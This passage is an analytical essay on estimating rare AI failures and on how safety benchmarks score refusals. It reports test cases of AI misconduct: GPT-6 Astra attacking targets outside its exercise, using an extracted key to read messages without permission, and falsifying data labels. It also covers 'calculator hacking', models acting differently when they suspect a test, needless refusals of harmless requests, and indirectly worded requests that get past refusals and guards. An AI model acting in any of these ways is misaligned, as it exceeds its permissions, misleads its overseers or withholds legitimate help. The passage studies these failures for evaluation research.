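The altered model also has to produce every kind of failure that the original does. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls failure to do this under-coverage. Suppose half of the original's failures are of a second kind, which the altered model produces only once in a million answers. A sample of 500 will almost certainly contain none of them, so the estimate will be half the true rate. One sample in 2,000 will include such a failure, which then counts as 0.00005 / 0.000001 = 50 failures and makes the estimate about 1,000 times too high. Averaging the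 estimates from many samples would give the true rate, but a single sample almost never does.

Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per request and left out requests that produced no failures in those answers. The check is therefore weak evidence for their estimates far below one in 10,000. For one request to the model Phi-4, they estimated five failures in a trillion answers. They then had another AI model reword the request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safeguards. The worst wording had an estimated failure rate of 0.15%, about 300 million times higher. Even if the first estimate is badly wrong, the failure rate for one wording is a poor guide to how often the model fails when many people make the same request in their own words.

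In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the original model rather than an altered one. They start many answers and periodically shift effort to the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in failure, judging by the model's internal activity. In methods of this kind, the copies of an unfinished answer split its weight, so copying it doesn't inflate the estimate. How much computation this saves depends on whether failures give some sign before they happen.

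### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Some requests are much more likely than others to cause a failure, and the worst requests in a small test can help predict the worst in a larger set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability of failure for each test request and fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities. If Q(n) is the typical highest probability among n requests, they assume that:

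−log₁₀ Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

Here c and k are constants estimated from the data. Suppose the worst of 100 requests causes a failure once in a million answers (10^−6), and the worst of 1,000 once in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the formula predicts it will shrink by another third with each tenfold increase in requests. The worst of 10,000 requests should then fail about once in 460 answers, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums, gives reasons to expect this pattern but doesn't guarantee it.

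Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous mistake. It happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard distribution to all the test requests.

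Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the method's predictions of when the highest probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time. The method assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests, which fails if people change their requests in response to the model's refusals. Jones and colleagues also never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses requires a factor of a million.

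Angell and colleagues later tested this kind of forecasting on 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% of them to predict the worst failure rates among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the test was fairly easy because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and a random split would usually put different wordings of the same request in both.

### Estimating from the model's internals

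The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that can estimate the risk of catastrophic behavior without finding an input that causes it. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied a much simpler problem. They asked how often a small language model, given random inputs, would choose one particular token (a word or word fragment) as the next one. A model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and in their setup it chooses the highest-scoring token.

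The slides *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs* outline a method called Quadratic Logit Decomposition. It collects the scores for n inputs and splits each set of scores into two parts, one along a chosen direction and one containing the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part and calculates the share of the n² combinations in which the target token would have the highest score. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, so the method can estimate much rarer events than direct sampling can.

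The method assumes that the two parts are independent. Suppose the token wins only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual for one input in 1,000. The method will then estimate that the token wins on about one input in a million, even if the two parts are never unusual together and the true rate is zero.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared the available methods on models with one, two and four layers. The tokens' true probabilities, which Wu and Hilton had measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs, ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Importance sampling over inputs often found no examples of the rarest tokens and estimated their probability as zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series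 of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, nine steps that each have a one in ten chance give a probability of one in a billion. The method's estimates were less biased but more scattered.

The best method depended on how heavily the score penalized underestimates. Wu and Hilton had used this loss, where q is the true probability and p is the estimate:

loss = q / p − ln(q / p) − 1

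The loss is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate but only 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better under this loss because it rarely underestimated. When Parulekar and Liu made the penalties roughly equal, their own method did better on two of the models and nearly tied on the third. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

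*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), also from the Alignment Research Center, presents a method that calculates from the network's weights instead of sampling. The method is more efficient than sampling, but only on simple, untrained networks with random weights. These methods are still a long way from estimating how often a commercial AI agent will delete someone's files.

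### Searching for failures

Testers can also look for failures deliberately, using automated auditing tools to search on a large scale. Typically, one AI model sets up a scenario, plays the user and invents the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. Another model grades the transcript. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, distinguish exploring what rare events are like from estimating how often they happen. Auditing tools are good at exploring, but the failure rates they produce don't measure how often the model fails in deployment.

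OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the model that the UK AI Security Institute ran with one such tool, a version of Petri. The institute simulated hard cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500, or 0.4%.

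To turn such figures into a deployment rate, a tester would have to know how common each situation is:

deployment rate = sum over all situations of (share of use × failure rate in that situation)

If one use in 100,000 resembled the first version of the exercise, that situation would contribute about 1.2 failures per million uses. An auditing tool can measure the failure rate in the situations it creates, but not how often those situations occur in real use. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can turn up failures too rare ever to happen in practice and can miss others by looking in the wrong place.

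A search also finds more failures the longer it runs. The security company Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in outside content could take control of Astra. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 0.6% chance.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can avoid guessing how common each situation is by building tests from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with earlier OpenAI models, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. They then compared the failure rates in these replies with the rates after release.

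Their data also show how far a rate on selected prompts can be from the rate in use. OpenAI's "challenging prompts" come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. For GPT-5.4, the two rates were:

| Type of unsafe answer | Rate on challenging prompts | Rate in ordinary use | First rate divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | about 1,200 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% | about 150 |
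| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | about 60 |
| Extremism | 0% | 0.005% | 0 |

Of these four types, violence had the highest rate on the challenging prompts, but sexual content was about eight times as common as violence in use, so no single conversion factor could turn the first column into the second.

The replayed conversations gave better estimates. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real system. Overall, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous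 model worked about as well as the simulation. When rates changed by at least half, the simulation beat that assumption in 8 of 11 categories.

The rule of three also applies to replayed conversations. With about 700,000 samples, it gives a bound of 4.3 failures per million. Williams and colleagues could rule out new kinds of misbehavior only at rates above about 29 per million, because they assumed that an audit might need ten examples to notice a new kind and allowed for up to ten new kinds. They acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

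### When most of the alarms are false

People can't read hundreds of thousands of transcripts, so testers use AI models to detect the bad ones, and the detector's mistakes can easily outnumber the failures. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 is bad, and a detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. In a million transcripts:

| | Bad transcript | Good transcript | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
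| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The detector's accuracy is (900 + 989,010) / 1,000,000, or 99.0%. A detector that never flagged anything would score 99.9%, just as the forecaster who never predicted a tornado beat Finley. Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, about 8%, are right. The detector is still useful, because reviewers can find 90% of the bad transcripts by reading about 1% of the total. For half of its flags to be right, its false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%.

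The share of transcripts that a detector flags is therefore a poor estimate of the failure rate. Here it is 1.09%, almost 11 times the true rate of 0.1%. A tester who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this:

failure rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

When failures are rare, a small mistake about the false alarm rate can ruin the correction. If the tester assumes a rate of 1.1% when it is really 1%, the estimated failure rate comes out below zero.

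False alarms matter even more when a single flagged answer makes the whole request count as a failure. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model that gave 10,000 answers to each request would appear to fail on 63% of requests. False alarms probably don't explain much of Angell and colleagues' 74% for Llama, because another model in the same test, Olmo-3-7B, had a flagged answer on only 17.9% of requests. The judge therefore can't have wrongly flagged more than about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers.

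### How developers report rare failures

Developers publish their safety tests in system cards. To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor rated the severity of any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission. Severity 4 means the behavior is part of a broader misaligned plan.

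The card also includes a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which Astra could falsify data labels during a simulated research task. In some runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. The intervals below follow from the published counts if the runs are independent, and the rule of three gives the upper limits for the rows with no failures:

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Failures or flags | Runs | Rate | 95% interval |
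|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks, severity 3 or higher | 34 | 54,218 | 0.063% | 0.043% to 0.088% |
| Coding tasks, severity 4 | 0 | 54,218 | 0% | up to 0.006% |
| False labels, harm not explained | 17 | 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.10% to 0.27% |
| False labels, harm explained | 0 | 20,000 | 0% | up to 0.015% |
| Attacks outside the exercise, internet access not mentioned | 60 | 499 | 12% | 9% to 15% |
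| Attacks outside the exercise, internet access ruled out | 2 | 500 | 0.4% | 0.05% to 1.4% |

The coding figures count flags, which may include false alarms, although the examples OpenAI describes seem genuine. In one, Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking. The zero for severity 4 is harder to interpret. The monitor has only ever given that rating by mistake or in artificial tests, so nobody knows how reliably it would recognize a real case. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

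Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 compares models by their overall scores on an automated behavioral audit. These scores can show whether a model has improved, but they do not measure how often it fails in use. Anthropic found some rare problems only by monitoring the model's use inside the company. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that reliably identifying the most concerning behaviors before release "remains challenging".

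Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, and it labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of both real and replayed conversations. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 0.76% for the models that originally did the work. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which Astra or its predecessor showed such awareness, Astra had 57% fewer severe flags than its predecessor, close to the 53% found with those tasks included. The UK institute found that Astra often considered whether its exercises were simulated, but the institute could not tell how much this affected Astra's actions.

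In Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low failure rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, given this much awareness and only three days of testing. If a tester discarded half of the 20,000 clean runs because the model mentioned being tested, the upper bound on the failure rate would double to 0.03%. The tester would still miss any runs in which the model suspected a test but didn't mention it.

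## Which models look safest under which score?

The answer depends on whether the score penalizes needless refusals, and on whether the test includes harmful requests that look innocent. Take an invented test of 1,000 requests and three invented models. The table shows how many requests each model refuses:

| | Openly harmful (180) | Harmful, innocently worded (20) | Harmless (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
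| Model A | 180 | 0 | 80 |
| Model B | 170 | 16 | 40 |
| Model C | 180 | 20 | 800 |

On the openly harmful requests, A and C score 100% and B scores 94%. Peirce's score, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, ranks B first. B refuses 93% of all harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, so it gets 0.88. A refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, so it gets 0.80. C gets zero because it refuses everything.

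A could still be the better choice, depending on what each error costs. B answers ten openly harmful requests that A refuses. In return, it refuses 16 innocently worded ones that A answers, and it answers 40 harmless ones that A refuses. A is better if:

10 × cost of answering an openly harmful request > 16 × cost of answering an innocently worded one + 40 × cost of a needless refusal

If a needless refusal has a weight of 1 and answering an innocently worded harmful request has a weight of 10, the right side comes to 200. A then scores better if answering an openly harmful request has a weight above 20. The comparison also depends on the mix of requests. In the test, 10% of the harmful requests are innocently worded. If the real share were below about 6.5%, A would answer fewer harmful requests than B overall.

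### Refusing too much

XSTest, an early benchmark of needless refusals, has 250 harmless, hand-written requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. Llama 3 70B could soon answer nearly all of them, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger test. It used one language model to rewrite harmful requests into safe ones that still sounded alarming, and three others to vote on which were safe. This produced 80,000 requests, including a hard set of about 1,000 that several leading models refused.

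Among 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones was 0.89. Most models that looked safe also refused many harmless requests.

The hard set may exaggerate the problem. By Cui and colleagues' figures, up to 1.8% of the approved requests could be harmful. That would be about 1,400 of the 80,000, more than the whole hard set, and models presumably refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones. Some of the "needless" refusals may therefore be correct, much as a filter for hard exam questions also picks up questions with wrong answer keys.

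Later studies mostly found the same trade-off. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. Ability on two tests of refusing harmful requests correlated at −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on OR-Bench's hard set, where answering counts as success. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, also found a strong inverse relationship across 53 models.

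*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), an audit of 21 open models, however, found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless requests and giving unsafe answers to harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, refusing 0.8% of harmless requests and answering 0.16% of harmful ones unsafely. Airavata, a model for Indian languages, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still answered 11.7% of harmful ones unsafely.

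The studies may disagree because they tested different kinds of models. Making a model quicker to refuse means it answers fewer harmful requests but rejects more harmless ones, whereas giving it better judgment reduces both errors. Models with similar judgment will therefore show a clear trade-off, but a group that includes both Qwen and Airavata may not.

The older over-refusal tests now reveal little about leading models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) put thousands of harmless requests from public benchmarks to six current models and found the classic tests close to saturated. One way to make a harder test is to use a model's internals to find requests near its boundary between safe and unsafe. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) built MORBench this way, and models refused its requests far more often than OR-Bench's.

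### Do real rankings change?

Needless refusals can change the ranking of real models considerably. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, generated new harmful requests from records of real AI incidents, and new harmless requests that sound risky. They reported the results separately, but together the two sets of figures give Peirce's score for each of the 14 models in their main tables. Eight of them are:

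| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests answered | Peirce's score | Rank on harmful requests alone | Rank on Peirce's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-120B | 99.4% | 87.3% | 0.87 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3% | 67.8% | 0.67 | 2 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 83.9% | 0.83 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 96.9% | 92.8% | 0.90 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 93.8% | 96.3% | 0.90 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude 4.5 | 93.2% | 96.8% | 0.90 | 6 | 2 |
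| Gemini 3 | 55.5% | 100% | 0.56 | 13 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 51.7% | 98.7% | 0.50 | 14 | 14 |

Claude 3.5 falls from second to 11th because it refused almost a third of the harmless requests. The bottom three models stay where they are, since answering every harmless request can't make up for mishandling 30% to 50% of the harmful ones. Across all 14 models, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.67.

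Gemma-3-1B's new first place shows a weakness of Peirce's score. Gemma, a very small model, avoided false answers on factual questions only 46% of the time, while every other model did so at least 85% of the time. It gets full credit for answering a harmless request even if the answer is useless. The harmless requests were also deliberately borderline, so Claude 3.5 would probably refuse far fewer than a third of ordinary ones. With a realistic mix of requests, Claude 3.5 might recover much of what it lost.

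These scores still give every harmful request the same weight. No published study seems to have ranked current models on the same requests under both a plain refusal rate and a score that gives extra credit for surprising correct decisions. Such a ranking would require a baseline for each request and a record of how every model responded to it.

### Harm in ordinary wording

Tests with indirect wording come closest to filling that gap. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) uses three versions of each of 647 harmful requests, with the same aim but blunt, direct or indirect wording. The model Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. In 344 cases it refused the blunt version but answered a softer one, and for 86% of these, two independent graders both judged at least one answer harmful.

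Karne also tested guards, separate models that screen requests before the main model answers. Each guard's threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary harmless requests. The share of harmful requests they flagged was:

| Guard | Blunt wording | Indirect wording | Indirect requests that Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 4% |
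| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 55% |

The guard that did worst on blunt requests did best on indirect ones. Peirce's score wouldn't show this, because all four guards have the same false alarm rate. The ranking changes only when the tester separates the two kinds of harmful request.

The last column is close to a score weighted by surprise, with Gemma's own behavior as the baseline. Flagging a request that Gemma would refuse anyway adds no protection, so it gets no credit. Llama Guard 3 looks excellent on blunt requests, but it flagged only 4% of the indirect requests that Gemma didn't refuse on its own.

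The 1% false alarm rate was measured on ordinary conversations, and a guard may wrongly flag harmless requests much more often when they are worded indirectly. When Karne trained Qwen3Guard to recognize indirect harm, the model initially flagged more harmless text too. Adding harmless examples with the same range of wording partly fixed this.

Ordinary tasks can also expose private information. When Deniz and colleagues asked models to paraphrase confidential documents, the models repeated the private details 94% of the time on average. GPT-5 did so in 93% of these cases, but never when the request looked like a database query. Some of this may not count as harm, because a doctor may have good reasons to want a patient's record rewritten.

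Other tests spread the harm over several steps. AgentHarm, for example, gives an AI agent a harmful task and measures how much of it the agent completes. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared AgentHarm with a more conventional test that uses forbidden requests written to get around models' safeguards. After adjustment for the models' general knowledge, the two tests' rankings of 19 models largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.72, though the interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97).

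AgentHarm's ranking of models was much less similar to that of R-Judge, which asks models to spot unsafe behavior in records of what other agents did. With seven models, safety on AgentHarm and the share of benign records that models correctly cleared had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. Wang and colleagues found that a quarter of random groups of seven would show a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so comparisons of safety rankings that cover only a few models deserve little trust.

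### Safety scores that measure capability

A model may also do well on a safety test simply because it is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave that name to presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into a single score for each of 26 chat models, using the weighted sum that captured the most variation between models. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer:

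| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognizing right and wrong) | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench (giving answers people prefer) | +0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions (avoiding stereotypes) | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI (avoiding unethical behavior in games) | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy (not just agreeing with the user) | −0.67 |

Scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics or truth mostly rose with capability, while more capable models did worse on some tests of how they behave. A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since a model that knows which medicines are dangerous is safer to consult. But a developer could raise such a score just by training a larger model.

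Later work supports a narrower version of the claim. Desai and colleagues also found that many tests of ethics and bias ranked models in much the same order as capability tests. Refusal and over-refusal tests were exceptions. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents are inclined to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general quality and safety.

The choice of score can decide whether a safety test tracks capability. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated at 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which ranks models exactly as Peirce's score does. MMLU scores correlated at only 0.16 with the share of benign records that a model correctly cleared. Recognizing danger seems to require more knowledge than not flagging harmless behavior.

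Low capability can also look like safety. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, although it was near the bottom on a graduate-level science test. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent finishes, so an agent that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses.

### Would weighting by surprise help?

Weighting by surprise could make safetywashing worse if the baseline is an older, weaker model. Suppose that model handles one request safely 95% of the time and another 20% of the time. A newer model then earns 0.07 bits for handling the first safely and 2.3 bits for the second. The baseline alone can't show whether the extra credit rewards knowledge or better behavior. The older model may have failed because it lacked the information that two chemicals react, or it may have had that information and answered anyway.

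Proper scoring rules don't solve this either. Ren and colleagues found that models' Brier scores on MMLU correlated at 0.96 with their accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error. Both the Brier score and the information score, whatever its baseline, reward accuracy as well as calibration.

Safety progress would be better measured against the average result of equally capable models. If weak models handle 50% of a test's requests safely on average and strong ones 90%, a weak model that scores 60% is ten points better than expected, while a strong one that scores 88% is two points worse. The weak model's developers have apparently done better safety work. A customer should still prefer the strong model, which fails on 12% of requests instead of 40%. Desai and colleagues suggest a similar adjustment for general ability as future work.

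### What indexes and headline charts average

An average of safety tests can favor refusal because it includes more tests that reward it. Five of the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied reward refusing harmful requests, and only OR-Bench directly penalizes refusing harmless ones. A model that refused everything could get nearly full marks on those five and average more than 60% across all eight. The researchers advise reporting each ability separately and justifying the weights in any average.

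Differences between models can also cancel out when a score averages tests that favor different models. Deniz and colleagues compared their results with an established leaderboard that combines seven tests of refusal with two that check whether a model's output contains harmful language. Across 24 models, the combined ranking had essentially no correlation (−0.02) with the ranking on their new harmful requests. The correlation was 0.67 for the seven refusal tests alone, which means that about five in six pairs of models were in the same order. The two output tests tended to favor the models that did worse on the new requests.

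An average can also hide which answers a model got right. R-Judge's main measure is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Wang and colleagues calculated that answering "unsafe" every time scores 0.69, higher than five of 21 real models. OpenAI's o3-mini, which cleared 97% of benign records, scored 0.70. Llama-3.1-8B cleared only 4% of them, yet its published error rates give it almost the same F1. Balanced accuracy separates the two models, at 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B.

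The best-known public index grades companies instead of models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, from whistleblower protection to military use. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each with a C. Only four of the indicators are safety benchmarks, all in one of the six domains.

The experts chose their own weights, so nobody can calculate exactly how much the benchmarks count. If all domains had equal weight, and all indicators within a domain did too, the four benchmarks would make up about 7% of the total. Raising a company's results on all four by a full grade point would then add about 0.07 to its overall score. That could reverse the order of Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87), but the leaders are at least 0.27 apart. Scoring refusals differently would therefore hardly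 affect this index, which mostly measures what companies do and disclose.

Developers' own reports sometimes show both kinds of error. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. A chart of malicious requests alone would have shown only the improvement. Reporting only how rarely a model refuses harmless requests can be just as incomplete. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 rarely did so in Anthropic's standard safety tests, but they handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models.

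Some drawbacks of caution appear only in capability scores. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis included these answers in its scores, while Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks.

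Anthropic says the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions and sometimes catch harmless requests. If they triggered in 4% of sessions and one session in 1,000 were malicious, at least 39 of every 40 alarms would be false. That rate could still be reasonable, because the user gets an answer from another capable model and a missed attack might do serious damage. Anthropic deliberately kept a wide margin for Fable 5.1 that blocks some benign uses, but the model has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

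### The case for simple refusal scores

One advantage of simple refusal scores is that different testers can get similar results. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, gave measures of ability that correlated at 0.89 in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data. Testers can often recognize a refusal without expert judgment. Cui and colleagues found that searching for typical refusal phrases gave refusal rates within 2.4 percentage points of those based on GPT-4's judgments for the two models they checked.

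Judging whether an answer is harmful is less reproducible than judging whether the model refused. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave an AI judge 12 differently worded sets of instructions. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that it called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and the share varied by more than 13 points for four of the six models tested. Al Hasan and Biswas found that two AI judges agreed closely on needless refusals but much less on harmful answers.

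Refusing openly harmful requests is also a minimum that every model should meet, because exploiting a failure takes no skill. Model B leads on Peirce's score even though it failed on ten of these requests. A test that nearly every model passes is little use for ranking, but it can still show that a new version has become worse.

A developer can use refusal scores as release requirements without ranking models by them. Suppose it requires a model to refuse at least 99% of openly harmful requests and 75% of harmful ones that are innocently worded, and to answer at least 90% of harmless ones. Model B fails the first requirement, A fails the second and C fails the third, so the developer would have to improve one of them before releasing it.
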